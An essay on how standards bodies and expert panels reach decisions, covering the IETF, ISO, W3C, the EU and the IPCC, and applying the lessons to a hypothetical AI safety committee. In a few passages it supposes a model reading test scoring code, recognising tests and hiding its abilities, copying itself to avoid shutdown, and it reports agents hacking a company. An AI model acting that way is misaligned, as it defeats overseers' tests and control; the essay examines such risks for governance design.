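The IETF does its technical work in working groups, mostly by email. According to *Working Group Guidelines* (Bradner, 1998), anyone can join a group's mailing list, and people take part as individual engineers rather than as representatives of organisations. The groups have no fixed membership and so no electorate. If they decided by vote, a company could win by telling its staff to sign up.

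IETF working groups decide by rough consensus. Bradner's rules let the "dominant view" prevail and have the chair determine what it is, specifying only that 51% is too little and 99% is more than enough. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, rejected the idea that percentages can establish consensus. Under Resnick's nonbinding guidance, a proposal has rough consensus once the group has understood and properly considered every objection, and has either dealt with it or found a good reason not to, even if some objectors remain unhappy. Requiring full consensus would let one stubborn person stop everything by repeating "no".

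Much depends on how the chair words the question. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with format A, people who merely prefer format B will object, and vice versa. Resnick recommends asking whether anyone can't live with A, and why, which separates choices that people dislike from choices that won't work.

Resnick also doesn't count exhaustion as agreement. If objectors give up because they are tired, their objection still needs an answer. He rules out deals in which two sides drop their objections to each other's proposals, as business partners often do to escape a deadlock, because the result would contain two unsolved problems instead of one.

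To gauge which way a meeting leans, the chair may ask each side in turn to hum. Nobody can count hums precisely, which reminds everyone that they aren't voting. If a few people hum loudly for A and many hum half-heartedly for B, the chair might discuss A first, since B's supporters may have no real objection to it. After an even split, some groups have tossed a coin to choose which proposal to discuss first. The proposal that wins the toss still fails if someone finds a fatal flaw in it. Hums can mislead, because some people hum louder than others and the wording or order of the questions can change the result.

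Anyone who thinks the chair is wrong can appeal, first to the chair, then to the area director who supervises the group, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists mainly of the area directors, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). btw.media's *RFC 2026 and the rights of an objector* gives two grounds for an appeal: the group didn't properly consider the person's views, or it made a technical choice that seriously endangers the work. Objectors have two months to appeal, but the people who hear appeals have no fixed deadline. Appeals don't normally delay publication, according to btw.media's *The appeal that takes longer than the implementation*, and each product that adopts a disputed standard in the meantime makes the standard harder to reverse.

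Area directors appoint the chairs and can replace them. A committee chooses the area directors for two-year terms, and its ten voting members are drawn at random from experienced volunteers. A company that wanted friendly chairs therefore could not know in advance which committee members to influence.

### One objection against a hundred supporters

Resnick describes a working group in which 100 people want to approve a new protocol and five don't. The five point out that the protocol will congest the network and has no way of slowing down when that happens. Nobody replies. The chair calls for final comments, and 100 people write that the document is ready.

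In a vote, the protocol would pass with 95% support. Under rough consensus it can't go ahead, because none of the 100 messages addresses congestion. The group could add a way for the protocol to slow down, or show by measurement that congestion won't occur. It could also accept the problem and give a reason, such as that the protocol will run only on private networks with plenty of spare capacity. After any of these, the chair could approve the protocol even if the five still objected.

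Suppose six of seven members of an AI safety committee support a release, and the seventh notices that testers left the scoring code in a folder the model could read. Six votes would be enough under any threshold short of unanimity. Under rough consensus, the committee would first have to check the logs or repeat the tests. If the logs showed that the model never opened the folder, the release could go ahead even if the seventh member still objected.

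Resnick also considers the reverse case, in which five people support a proposal and 100 oppose it. A small group of experts chooses a well-understood algorithm over a more elegant one, after discussing both. The elegant algorithm's inventor then gets 100 people, mostly company colleagues, to write in support of it. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. The chair may then find rough consensus for the original choice, though Resnick admits that this decision would be very hard to make and to defend on appeal.

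*Making Decisions in the IETF* (Nottingham and Resnick, July 2026) proposes a more formal version of these ideas. A chair would have to classify each remaining objection as "upheld", which blocks the proposal, or "discounted", which doesn't, and record the reasons. Chairs could discount an objection if it is incoherent, if it repeats an earlier one without new grounds, or if the objector has no real reply to the group's answer. The paper's proposal isn't IETF policy, but a separate draft, *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, Schinazi and Bradner, 2026), would replace the 1998 rules.

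### The dispute over post-quantum encryption

A recent argument over encryption tested how much freedom chairs have. In TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, two computers start each connection by agreeing on a secret key. Quantum computers might one day break the older key-agreement methods, so engineers are adopting ML-KEM, which the US government standardised in 2024. A "hybrid" combines ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker has to break both. In 2025 the TLS working group considered a draft that would let computers use ML-KEM alone.

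Supporters thought the standalone version was simpler and pointed to customers, including governments, who needed it. Opponents saw no reason to give up a second layer of protection that adds almost no overhead. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, put the hybrid's overhead at 32 bytes and less than a millisecond. If someone later finds a flaw in ML-KEM, an attacker who has been recording standalone traffic could read all of it.

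Thirty people answered a call in April 2025 on whether to adopt the draft as a project. Twenty-three were in favour, six against and one ambivalent. Turner (2025), one of the group's two chairs, declared consensus. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein disagreed and asked the chairs to begin by explaining how they had evaluated the responses.

The appeals lasted more than a year, and much of the argument was about procedure. The steering group, the IESG, denied the first appeal in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) without deciding whether consensus existed. The area director, Paul Wouters, had declined to process Bernstein's complaint because Bernstein had refused in it to grant certain rights that the IETF requires from contributors, and the IESG told Bernstein to file it again. Bernstein appealed again, and Wouters then reviewed the responses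 and agreed with the chairs.

The IAB denied a later appeal in June 2026. Participants began quoting parts of its decision against one another, so it issued a clarification, which Wouters (2026) posted in full. The IAB had criticised Wouters's first summary of the responses as inaccurate, but it hadn't found that consensus was absent or that the chairs had exceeded their discretion. Staying within that discretion is a much easier test for a chair to pass than being right about consensus. Nottingham and Resnick would prevent even this dispute in future cases, because they think a chair needs consensus to publish a draft but not to adopt it as a project.

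Publication took three attempts. In December 2025 the chairs found no consensus to publish. During the second attempt, in February 2026, Kobeissi (2026) asked the chairs to record a "blocking objection", and another participant replied that rough consensus isn't based on vetoes. Nobody at the IETF has a veto, but an objection the group hasn't answered does block a proposal.

The third attempt began on 24 June. In *WG Last Call*, Salowey (2026), the other chair, listed what had changed: the IETF would now recommend a hybrid, new rules would forbid reusing certain keys, and three other standards organisations had asked for the document. Salowey then asked whether people supported publication and told them not to discuss it further, since most of the arguments had come up several times. If there was no consensus this time, the group would drop the draft.

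This looked much like the end-of-discussion vote Resnick had warned about. It was hard to avoid after more than a year of repeated attempts, but the earlier rounds had favoured the draft's supporters, because a failed attempt only meant waiting for another, while a successful one would produce a permanent document. The promise to drop the draft was therefore a useful safeguard, and making it from the beginning would have been fairer.

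Lee told an outside mailing list about the "vote" and its closing date. Wouters (2026) accused Lee of encouraging ballot-stuffing in an organisation that does not decide by voting. Lee denied telling anyone how to vote.

On 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus. According to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026), more people supported publication than opposed it, but the chairs didn't rely on the total. They put support among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise at "roughly 7/10". Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's work on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the numbers and the method. Salowey answered that the emails were public, that rough consensus has no threshold, and that the chairs would not release any further analysis.

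Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks the group reached a defensible answer but shouldn't have published a fraction without explaining it. This criticism is fair, because although chairs can defeat ballot stuffing by leaving out newcomers, they are also choosing who gets counted, and a reader can't tell whether they chose fairly. A list of the main objections, each with the answer the chairs found sufficient, would have been more useful than any number.

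The draft, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), is now in the queue for publication as an informational document. The official registry will mark standalone ML-KEM "N" under "recommended" and the main hybrid "Y". An "N" means that the IETF has made no statement on whether the method is suitable. The group thus found rough consensus to describe the method, but not to endorse it. One opponent, the cryptographer Tanja Lange, expected readers to take publication as an endorsement anyway.

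### ISO's double threshold

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, one per country, combines consensus with formal votes. It defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The definition also requires an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments, but not unanimity. The word "important" gives committee chairs some discretion, much as chairs have at the IETF.

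Committees try to reach consensus while they draft a standard. Then the national bodies vote, and the draft must pass two tests:

1. At least two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members must be in favour. Participating members are the national bodies that have undertaken to contribute to the committee's work and vote on its drafts.
2. No more than a quarter of all the votes, including those from countries that don't participate in the committee, may be against.

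Abstentions don't count in either test, and a vote against counts only if it comes with technical reasons.

The first test keeps the countries that do the work from being outvoted by a larger number that don't, while the second protects a substantial minority anywhere in the organisation. If only participating members vote, the second test is stricter because it requires 75% in favour. A draft with the seven-in-ten support that the TLS chairs reported would fail that test if everyone else voted against it.

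### Office Open XML: changing who votes

A dispute over Microsoft's document format in 2007 and 2008 showed how a double threshold can come under pressure. ISO had approved a rival format, OpenDocument, in 2006, and some governments wanted to use only open standards for their files. Microsoft gave its own format, Office Open XML, to Ecma International, an industry standards body. Ecma approved it in December 2006 and submitted it to a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards. The text was about 6,000 pages long, and a fast-track procedure gave countries five months to vote on it.

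The committee had about 30 participating members before the vote and 41 by the time it closed in September 2007. A country's standards body could become a participating member by asking. Most of the older members that took a side voted against the format. Most of the newcomers voted for it, but it still failed both tests.

| Test | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour (at least two thirds needed) | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
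| All national bodies against (no more than a quarter allowed) | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

The newcomers mattered because only participating members' votes counted in the first test. Countries outside the committee could already vote in the second, and 34 of them had supported the format while only three opposed it. With those votes, the format would have passed the second test if one opponent had abstained. A country that became a participating member could make its vote count in both tests.

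Something similar happened inside some national bodies. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the relevant committee just before it voted to support the format. A Microsoft employee had suggested to partners that they might get marketing help in return. Microsoft said this was one employee's mistake. The Swedish standards institute cancelled the result because one participant had voted twice, and Sweden abstained.

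After the September vote, countries could try to resolve their objections and then change their votes. They had submitted more than 3,500 comments, which Ecma addressed in 1,027 proposed responses. National delegations met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 and had time to discuss only a small share of the responses. They settled most of the rest in a single written ballot. Under Resnick's standard, many of the objections settled by ballot would still have been open, because nobody had discussed whether Ecma's responses were adequate.

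By the end of March, several older members had changed from no to yes, including Britain, Japan and South Korea. Norway also changed, although most of its technical committee was opposed. Thirteen of the committee's 23 members later resigned. The format passed both tests, but it would have failed the first if three of the 24 participating members in favour had voted against it.

The usual account, that Microsoft won by enlarging the electorate, explains the first vote better than the second. The new members turned what would have been a clear defeat into a close one, which made it worthwhile to keep going. But the final victory also needed existing members to switch. Some may have switched because Ecma had agreed to many changes, and others because of lobbying.

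Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, mainly over how the Geneva meeting had handled their comments. The management boards of ISO and the IEC heard that the appeals lacked enough support to proceed, and rejected them in August 2008. ISO published the standard that November. As at the IETF, the objectors appealed to the institution whose procedure they were challenging.

When a bloc recruits members for one decision, it can also leave the body unable to make later ones. The subcommittee responsible for document formats had gained many participating members too, and its ballots were valid only if at least half of them voted. Many of the newcomers voted only on Microsoft's format, so several routine ballots failed in autumn 2007.

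A simple defence against packing the vote is to settle who can vote before a dispute begins. A body could let new members speak at once but vote only after a year, or count only the votes of those who were members when the proposal arrived. An AI committee whose members are organisations would need such a rule, because a large developer has many suppliers and customers that could join and vote with it.

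### The European committee writing AI standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves the technical details to standards. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC created a joint committee, JTC 21, to write most of these standards.

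Experts from national standards bodies draft the texts in working groups and try to reach consensus. The national bodies comment and vote on each draft at the enquiry stage, and normally vote again on the final text. A standard needs support from at least 55% of the national bodies that vote, and the supporting bodies must represent at least 65% of the population of the voting countries. If only the EU's 27 countries vote, Germany, France and Italy can block a standard together, because they have about 47% of the population.

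The tactic that helped Office Open XML wouldn't work well in CEN and CENELEC, because they have one member for each country and a few small countries can't supply 65% of the population. Companies can still gain influence by sending experts to the national committees and working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that about 55% of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. Large firms can pay people to attend years of meetings, which most consumer groups and universities can't afford.

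The European Commission asked for standards by April 2025 on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. The committee missed that deadline by a wide margin, partly because AI is hard to standardise. A standard for a pressure cooker can specify how much pressure the lid must withstand, but there is no established way to measure how much bias is too much in a hiring tool. Some companies wanted to reuse ISO's existing AI standards, but those mainly help an organisation manage its own risks, whereas the AI Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. The need for consensus among many volunteer experts also slowed the work.

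In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to speed up work on the standards. They allowed a standard to be published after a successful enquiry, without the final vote. They also asked a small group of experts already working on six of the most delayed drafts to finish them before the drafts went back to the working groups. The boards hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

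Some of the experts who had been writing the drafts objected that a selected few would now make choices that belonged to everyone. The boards answered that companies would soon have to obey the law whether or not the standards existed. The smaller group was the riskier of the two changes. National bodies can still reject a draft at the enquiry, but once a small group has written a complete text under a tight deadline, other experts will find it difficult to change its basic approach. The group that writes the first full draft therefore has some of the power that an agenda setter has in a vote.

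The draft on quality management was the first to reach the enquiry, at the end of October 2025. Three weeks later the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk systems until standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Under this proposal, anyone on the committee who disliked the law could have postponed it for a while by prolonging the argument. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to use fixed dates instead.

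JTC 21 can't block the law indefinitely. If its standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption of compliance. That gives the committee a strong reason to agree, as long as most members prefer their own compromise to the Commission's text. But a bloc that expects the Commission to take its side has less reason to compromise.

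### Formal objections at the World Wide Web Consortium

Groups at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for web pages and browsers, seek consensus, but anyone who still disagrees with a decision can file a formal objection. The objector must give reasons and should propose a change that would resolve the problem.

The consortium's staff first investigate and look for a compromise. If they can't find one, the objection goes to a council made up of the chief executive and the members of two boards. The member organisations elect most of these board members. The council tries to reach consensus but can uphold or overrule the objection by simple majority, with its chair breaking a tie, and it publishes its reasons. If at least 5% of the member organisations then support an appeal, every member organisation can vote on the decision.

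Until 2023, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, ruled on formal objections as director of the World Wide Web Consortium. The best-known case concerned Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard that helps browsers play copy-protected video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted companies to promise not to use copyright law to sue researchers who looked for security flaws in the system. Berners-Lee overruled the objections in July 2017. The foundation appealed, and in September member organisations backed the standard by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. The foundation then left the consortium.

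More technical discussion wouldn't have settled the W3C dispute, because both sides understood how the software worked and disagreed about whether a standards body should try to prevent lawsuits. The appeal at least made it clear that the members were choosing between values, and it gave every organisation a vote, which the TLS opponents never had. But a third of those who took a side voted against the standard and got nothing from the procedure.

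### When members share no test of a sound objection

Rough consensus works on the congestion problem because everyone in the group agrees that congestion is bad and knows fairly well how to test for it. The TLS group also agreed on many facts. Nobody claimed that ML-KEM was broken or denied that the hybrid offered extra protection. Members disagreed about whether a flaw that might never appear justified withholding a standard. Wouters thought the opponents' reasons rested largely on personal opinions about risk, but the opponents considered the missing safety margin itself a technical defect.

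Members of an AI oversight body are likely to have this kind of argument often. Suppose a cautious member objects to a release because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. The permissive members reply that it has passed every test. Two chairs could apply Nottingham and Resnick's rules honestly and reach different decisions. A chair who thinks the danger is remote could discount the objection because the member raised it last time and has no new grounds. A chair who fears a catastrophe could uphold it because another good result doesn't answer a complaint about the tests themselves.

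A chair who judges objections has more power than one with only a casting vote, because the chair can stop a proposal that nearly everyone supports or approve one that many oppose. Appeals do little to limit this power if the people who hear them consider only whether the chair acted reasonably.

The IETF can tolerate this partly because nobody has to use its standards. An engineer who lost the argument about standalone ML-KEM can keep using the hybrid. The IETF's informal motto also pairs rough consensus with "running code", so a standard that works badly may fail to spread. But people who object to the release of a dangerous model can't protect themselves by declining to use it, and the first evidence that the chair was wrong might be an accident.

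A committee can use rough consensus for narrow technical questions that it could send to an outside expert, such as whether the model could have seen the test answers. On such questions, one well-informed member should be able to block six others. The committee should vote on how much risk to accept, using a threshold and a default outcome it set in advance.

A committee can separate technical objections from disagreements about acceptable risk by asking objectors what evidence would satisfy them. A member who suspects that the model recognised the tests might ask for new tests that look exactly like ordinary use. If the committee runs them and the model does well, the chair can treat the objection as answered. Members who want to dismiss an objection should likewise have to name a result that would change their minds.

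This can disadvantage cautious members. Some may sincerely believe that no existing test could detect a deceptive model, and so be unable to name any evidence that would satisfy them. Their objection might still be correct. Sending it to a vote at least prevents the chair from rejecting it as confused, but a possibly decisive technical point then counts as only one vote among seven.

The committee also has to decide who sorts the objections. It could have two chairs, one acceptable to each bloc, who could set an objection aside only if both agree that the group has answered it. If they disagree, the committee could have 14 days to look for an answer before a vote. The chairs would also have to publish the objection and the best reply to it, so that members and outsiders could see what the vote was about.

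## Experts who disagree about AI risk

In 2023, researchers had 22 people with opposing views of AI risk spend eight weeks looking for evidence that would change their minds. They learned to explain each other's arguments well, but at the end, one group's typical estimate of the danger was still more than 100 times the other's.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them and what would settle their disagreement. The project took place at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events.

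Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in a forecasting tournament the year before. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some members of this concerned group.

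Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy. They argued on a private forum and held a video call with an opponent every two weeks. On each call, they had to summarise each other's views and then look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would shift their estimates. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the typical concerned participant spent 31.

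The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but the arguments don't explain all of that fall. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4.

In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did itself, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. The conditions also favoured persuasion, because the organisers had chosen people who argued well and cooperatively, and moderators stepped in when exchanges became hostile. Members of a real oversight body may have less time and more to lose by changing their minds in public.

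### Which questions divided them

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before the end of 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe should be if the event didn't happen.

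| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned, sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate (if yes, if no) | Sceptics' risk estimate (if yes, if no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
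| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.10% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80%, 10% | 21%, 21% | 0.10%, 0.10% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't all describe the same person.)

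For both groups, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The median sceptic would not have changed their view if the safety researchers had changed theirs. If a committee invites a distinguished expert to settle a dispute, one bloc will therefore probably listen while the other questions how the expert was chosen.

The first question in the table did most to bring the groups together. It concerned the findings of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or of a similar evaluator. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a concerned participant they call Yael, at 22.9%, and a sceptic they call Blake, at 0.2%. If evaluators found the three abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, widening the gap from about 23 percentage points to 30. If evaluators found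 nothing by the end of 2030, which both thought more likely, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to 19 points. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about one point, or 5%.

This pair would thus move closer to agreement mainly if evidence of the dangerous abilities did not appear. If the abilities did appear, the two would disagree more than before, just when a committee most needed to act.

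The groups disagreed much less about longer periods. Both put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 at about 90%. They also gave similar odds (40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics) that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, such as halving the population or making life miserable for most people. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. A sceptic who expects the change that late might support building a strong oversight body but vote against halting a current model.

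The groups differed on timing because they reasoned differently. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species would die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it extraordinary to claim that humans would keep control of something much cleverer than themselves. The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted.

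### What has happened since 2023

One of the project's questions now has an answer. Its list of problems included the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and a panel was to judge whether AI had supplied key pieces of any solution. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion. Two organisations that specialise in computer-checked mathematics endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

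The sceptics had thought this advance twice as likely as the concerned group had. Yet the median participant in each group expected it to make little difference, and the concerned group expected to become slightly less worried. A major advance can therefore leave a committee as divided as before.

Most of the other questions are still open. Congress has not required testing before release, although the MONITOR Act would. Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation, one of the five researchers in the table's second question, recently gave an estimate of 15%. His estimate covers a different event and period from the project's question, but it isn't evidence that concern is fading.

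Track records don't settle the argument either. In the 2022 tournament from which the sceptics were drawn, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both forecasts were too late, though the experts were closer. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, which also covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear weapons. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that would have proved little about its forecasts for 2100, because someone can be good at predicting test scores and bad at predicting how society will respond to powerful AI.

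Newer surveys also find wide disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel called LEAP. Its second round, in August and September 2025, had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025). A summary attached to its *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but differ widely on how fast and how large those effects will be. The institute had to revise its first report after a critic pointed out an error in how it had presented one question. Because the panel repeats questions, an oversight body could use it to see whether the same people's views are converging. In 2026, for example, the panel again answered its 2025 question about AI's effects by 2040, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

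*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe, which suggests a simpler explanation for the disagreement. Education might narrow the gap if lack of knowledge explains the lack of worry, but the lack of worry may come first, because people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. The 2023 sceptics had read the main arguments and questioned specialists but hardly changed their views, which is evidence against relying on education. A briefing for new committee members is still worthwhile, since it takes little effort and some of them may know less than those sceptics did.

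An oversight body therefore can't plan on its members agreeing before they have to decide. Discussion helps members find out what they disagree about, and it may also show that they agree on what to do. Several sceptics regarded their own estimates as worryingly high. One argued that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

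Members who will never agree on a probability can still agree on what to do if a particular thing happens. They can set an advance trigger, which specifies a test, a result and an action. The body commits to taking the action if the test gives that result, and it does so before anyone knows how the test will turn out.

Suppose the hypothetical safety committee of seven needs five votes to release a model that can act on its own online, and its three cautious members intend to block the release. The permissive bloc proposes a deal:

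1. The committee approves the model for six months, after which the approval lapses unless five members renew it.
2. An outside evaluator tests the model and every update for the three abilities in the METR question.
3. If the evaluator finds all three, the company withdraws the model for 90 days without another vote. Bringing it back takes five votes.

Suppose the cautious members put the chance of such a finding within six months at 25%, and the permissive members put it at 1%. (The 2023 groups gave those figures for the whole period to 2030.) The permissive members then expect the trigger to cause an average of 0.9 days of withdrawal, a small loss in exchange for a release they would otherwise not get. The cautious members expect an average of 22.5 days, all of them in the situation they fear most. They also won't have to find extra votes during a crisis.

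Because they disagree, both sides can think this deal favors them. If the permissive members also put the chance at 25%, they would expect to lose 22.5 days to the trigger and would bargain harder over it. Negotiation researchers call such deals contingent contracts. For example, a film studio and an actor who disagree about how popular a film will be can tie the actor's pay to ticket sales.

The trigger doesn't give the cautious bloc everything it needs. In the 2023 project, a clean record until 2030 would have left the median concerned participant's risk estimate at almost 23%, so six clean months should reassure such a member very little. The deal therefore has to make the approval expire even if the result is clean. A trigger also doesn't help against harm that comes without warning, or after someone has stolen a copy of the model.

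A trigger's wording matters as much as a motion's. The cautious bloc would prefer a trigger that withdraws the model unless the evaluator can rule out the dangerous abilities. Anthropic applied this kind of test in May 2025, when it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help to someone making biological or similar weapons, though it hadn't established that the model could do so.

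### Gaming a trigger, or rewriting it

Critics object that people follow triggers only until doing so becomes expensive. A company can choose an easy test, train a model until it passes, or give the evaluator too little time to discover what the model can do. The model might also recognise the test and hide its abilities.

Members can also dispute whether a result counts. One sceptic in the 2023 project, known as James, pointed out that an AI might have all three abilities "in a very weak, 'Yes, but only barely' form". Another question in the project was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive system after the system sought power, for instance by hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, but people could argue for months about whether a temporary halt to testing amounts to disabling a system. A committee can reduce such arguments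 by naming one evaluator whose written finding settles whether the trigger has been met, and by having someone other than the developer pay for the evaluation.

It is harder to prevent companies from rewriting their own safety rules. About a week before Anthropic applied stricter safeguards in May 2025, it narrowed the security standard they had to meet to exclude some insider threats. In February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that one company's pause would achieve little while competitors continued. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

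Some of these changes may have been sensible. A trigger written in 2023 might refer to a test that no longer measures anything useful, and a committee bound to it could withdraw a harmless model or keep a dangerous one. People also predict their own reactions badly. The concerned participants' median estimate of existential risk if two escalating AI disasters happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour on nearly the same question. Members should therefore take their time over a trigger before committing to it.

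A good rule would allow changes to the trigger but prevent anyone from making them to get a particular result. The charter could freeze the trigger once testing of a model begins, so that any amendment, stricter or looser, applies only to the next model. It could also require five votes for an amendment, the same as for a release. If the company's management can rewrite the trigger alone, the cautious bloc has given up its veto without getting a binding commitment in return.

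### The EU panel and its qualified alerts

The European Union has a scientific panel that advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. If the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk at European level, its members can vote to send the office a "qualified alert". The Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

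*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts and requires a simple majority of all members for an alert. On a full panel, an alert therefore needs 31 votes, and 30 members can block it. An absence has the same effect as a vote against, so if only 45 members take part, 69% of them must support the alert. The panel's rules must also cover a "silence procedure", in which a proposal usually passes unless someone objects by a deadline. This could make absences matter less.

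Only a third of the members, or 20 of 60, need to agree to authorise a request for information from a developer. This threshold is lower than the one for an alert, which suits a divided body because a minority that suspects a danger can seek evidence to persuade the others but can't issue an alert alone. However, the request has to come from the member in charge of a particular task, and the AI Office can refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate.

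The majority requirement for alerts is harder to defend. The Commission justified it by citing the possible consequences for the developer, but an alert doesn't halt anything. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, starting when it considers the alert complete. If 30 of the experts thought a model dangerous and 30 didn't, the office would surely want to know, but the rules don't provide for an alert in that case. A lower threshold might produce more false alarms, and officials might then stop taking alerts seriously. One solution would be to let a third of the members send an alert that states how many supported it.

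The Commission also selects the experts, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and decides whether to renew members' two-year terms. The selection rules cover expertise, independence from AI companies, nationality and gender balance, but not opinions about AI risk. The Commission could therefore, without breaking any rule, appoint experts who are less likely to raise concerns. The panel can't change its procedures without the agreement of a secretariat that the AI Office helps to run.

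### Reports that record disagreement

The International AI Safety Report is written without voting. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, including an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. The writers had full control of the content, so no government could veto a sentence. The report makes no policy recommendations.

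Where the experts disagree, the text describes the range of opinion. The 2025 edition reported that some experts considered a loss of human control over AI within several years implausible, others thought it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This approach is honest, and no bloc had to give up its view, but readers can't tell whether each view had three supporters or 50. The chair and the lead writers also have considerable power, like the chairs of internet standards groups, because they decide which disagreements are important enough to mention.

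The United Nations has since created a separate scientific panel on AI, with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposed the members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel writes an annual summary of the evidence, meant to inform policy without prescribing it. A government that objects can vote against the list of members or ignore the report, but it cannot block the panel on its own. However, the panel has no power over developers, and its findings may have little influence in a country that opposed it.

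### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control. Scientists write its long reports, and delegates from as many as 195 governments then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the full report. Delegates try to reach consensus. If they fail, the rules allow them to record differing views in the summary, but they often look for wording that nobody opposes or drop the passage instead.

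In 2014, governments meeting in Berlin removed most of a section on international cooperation from a report's summary. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the work on that subject, complained that they had cut almost three quarters of the text because each controversial sentence made some government uncomfortable. The material remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

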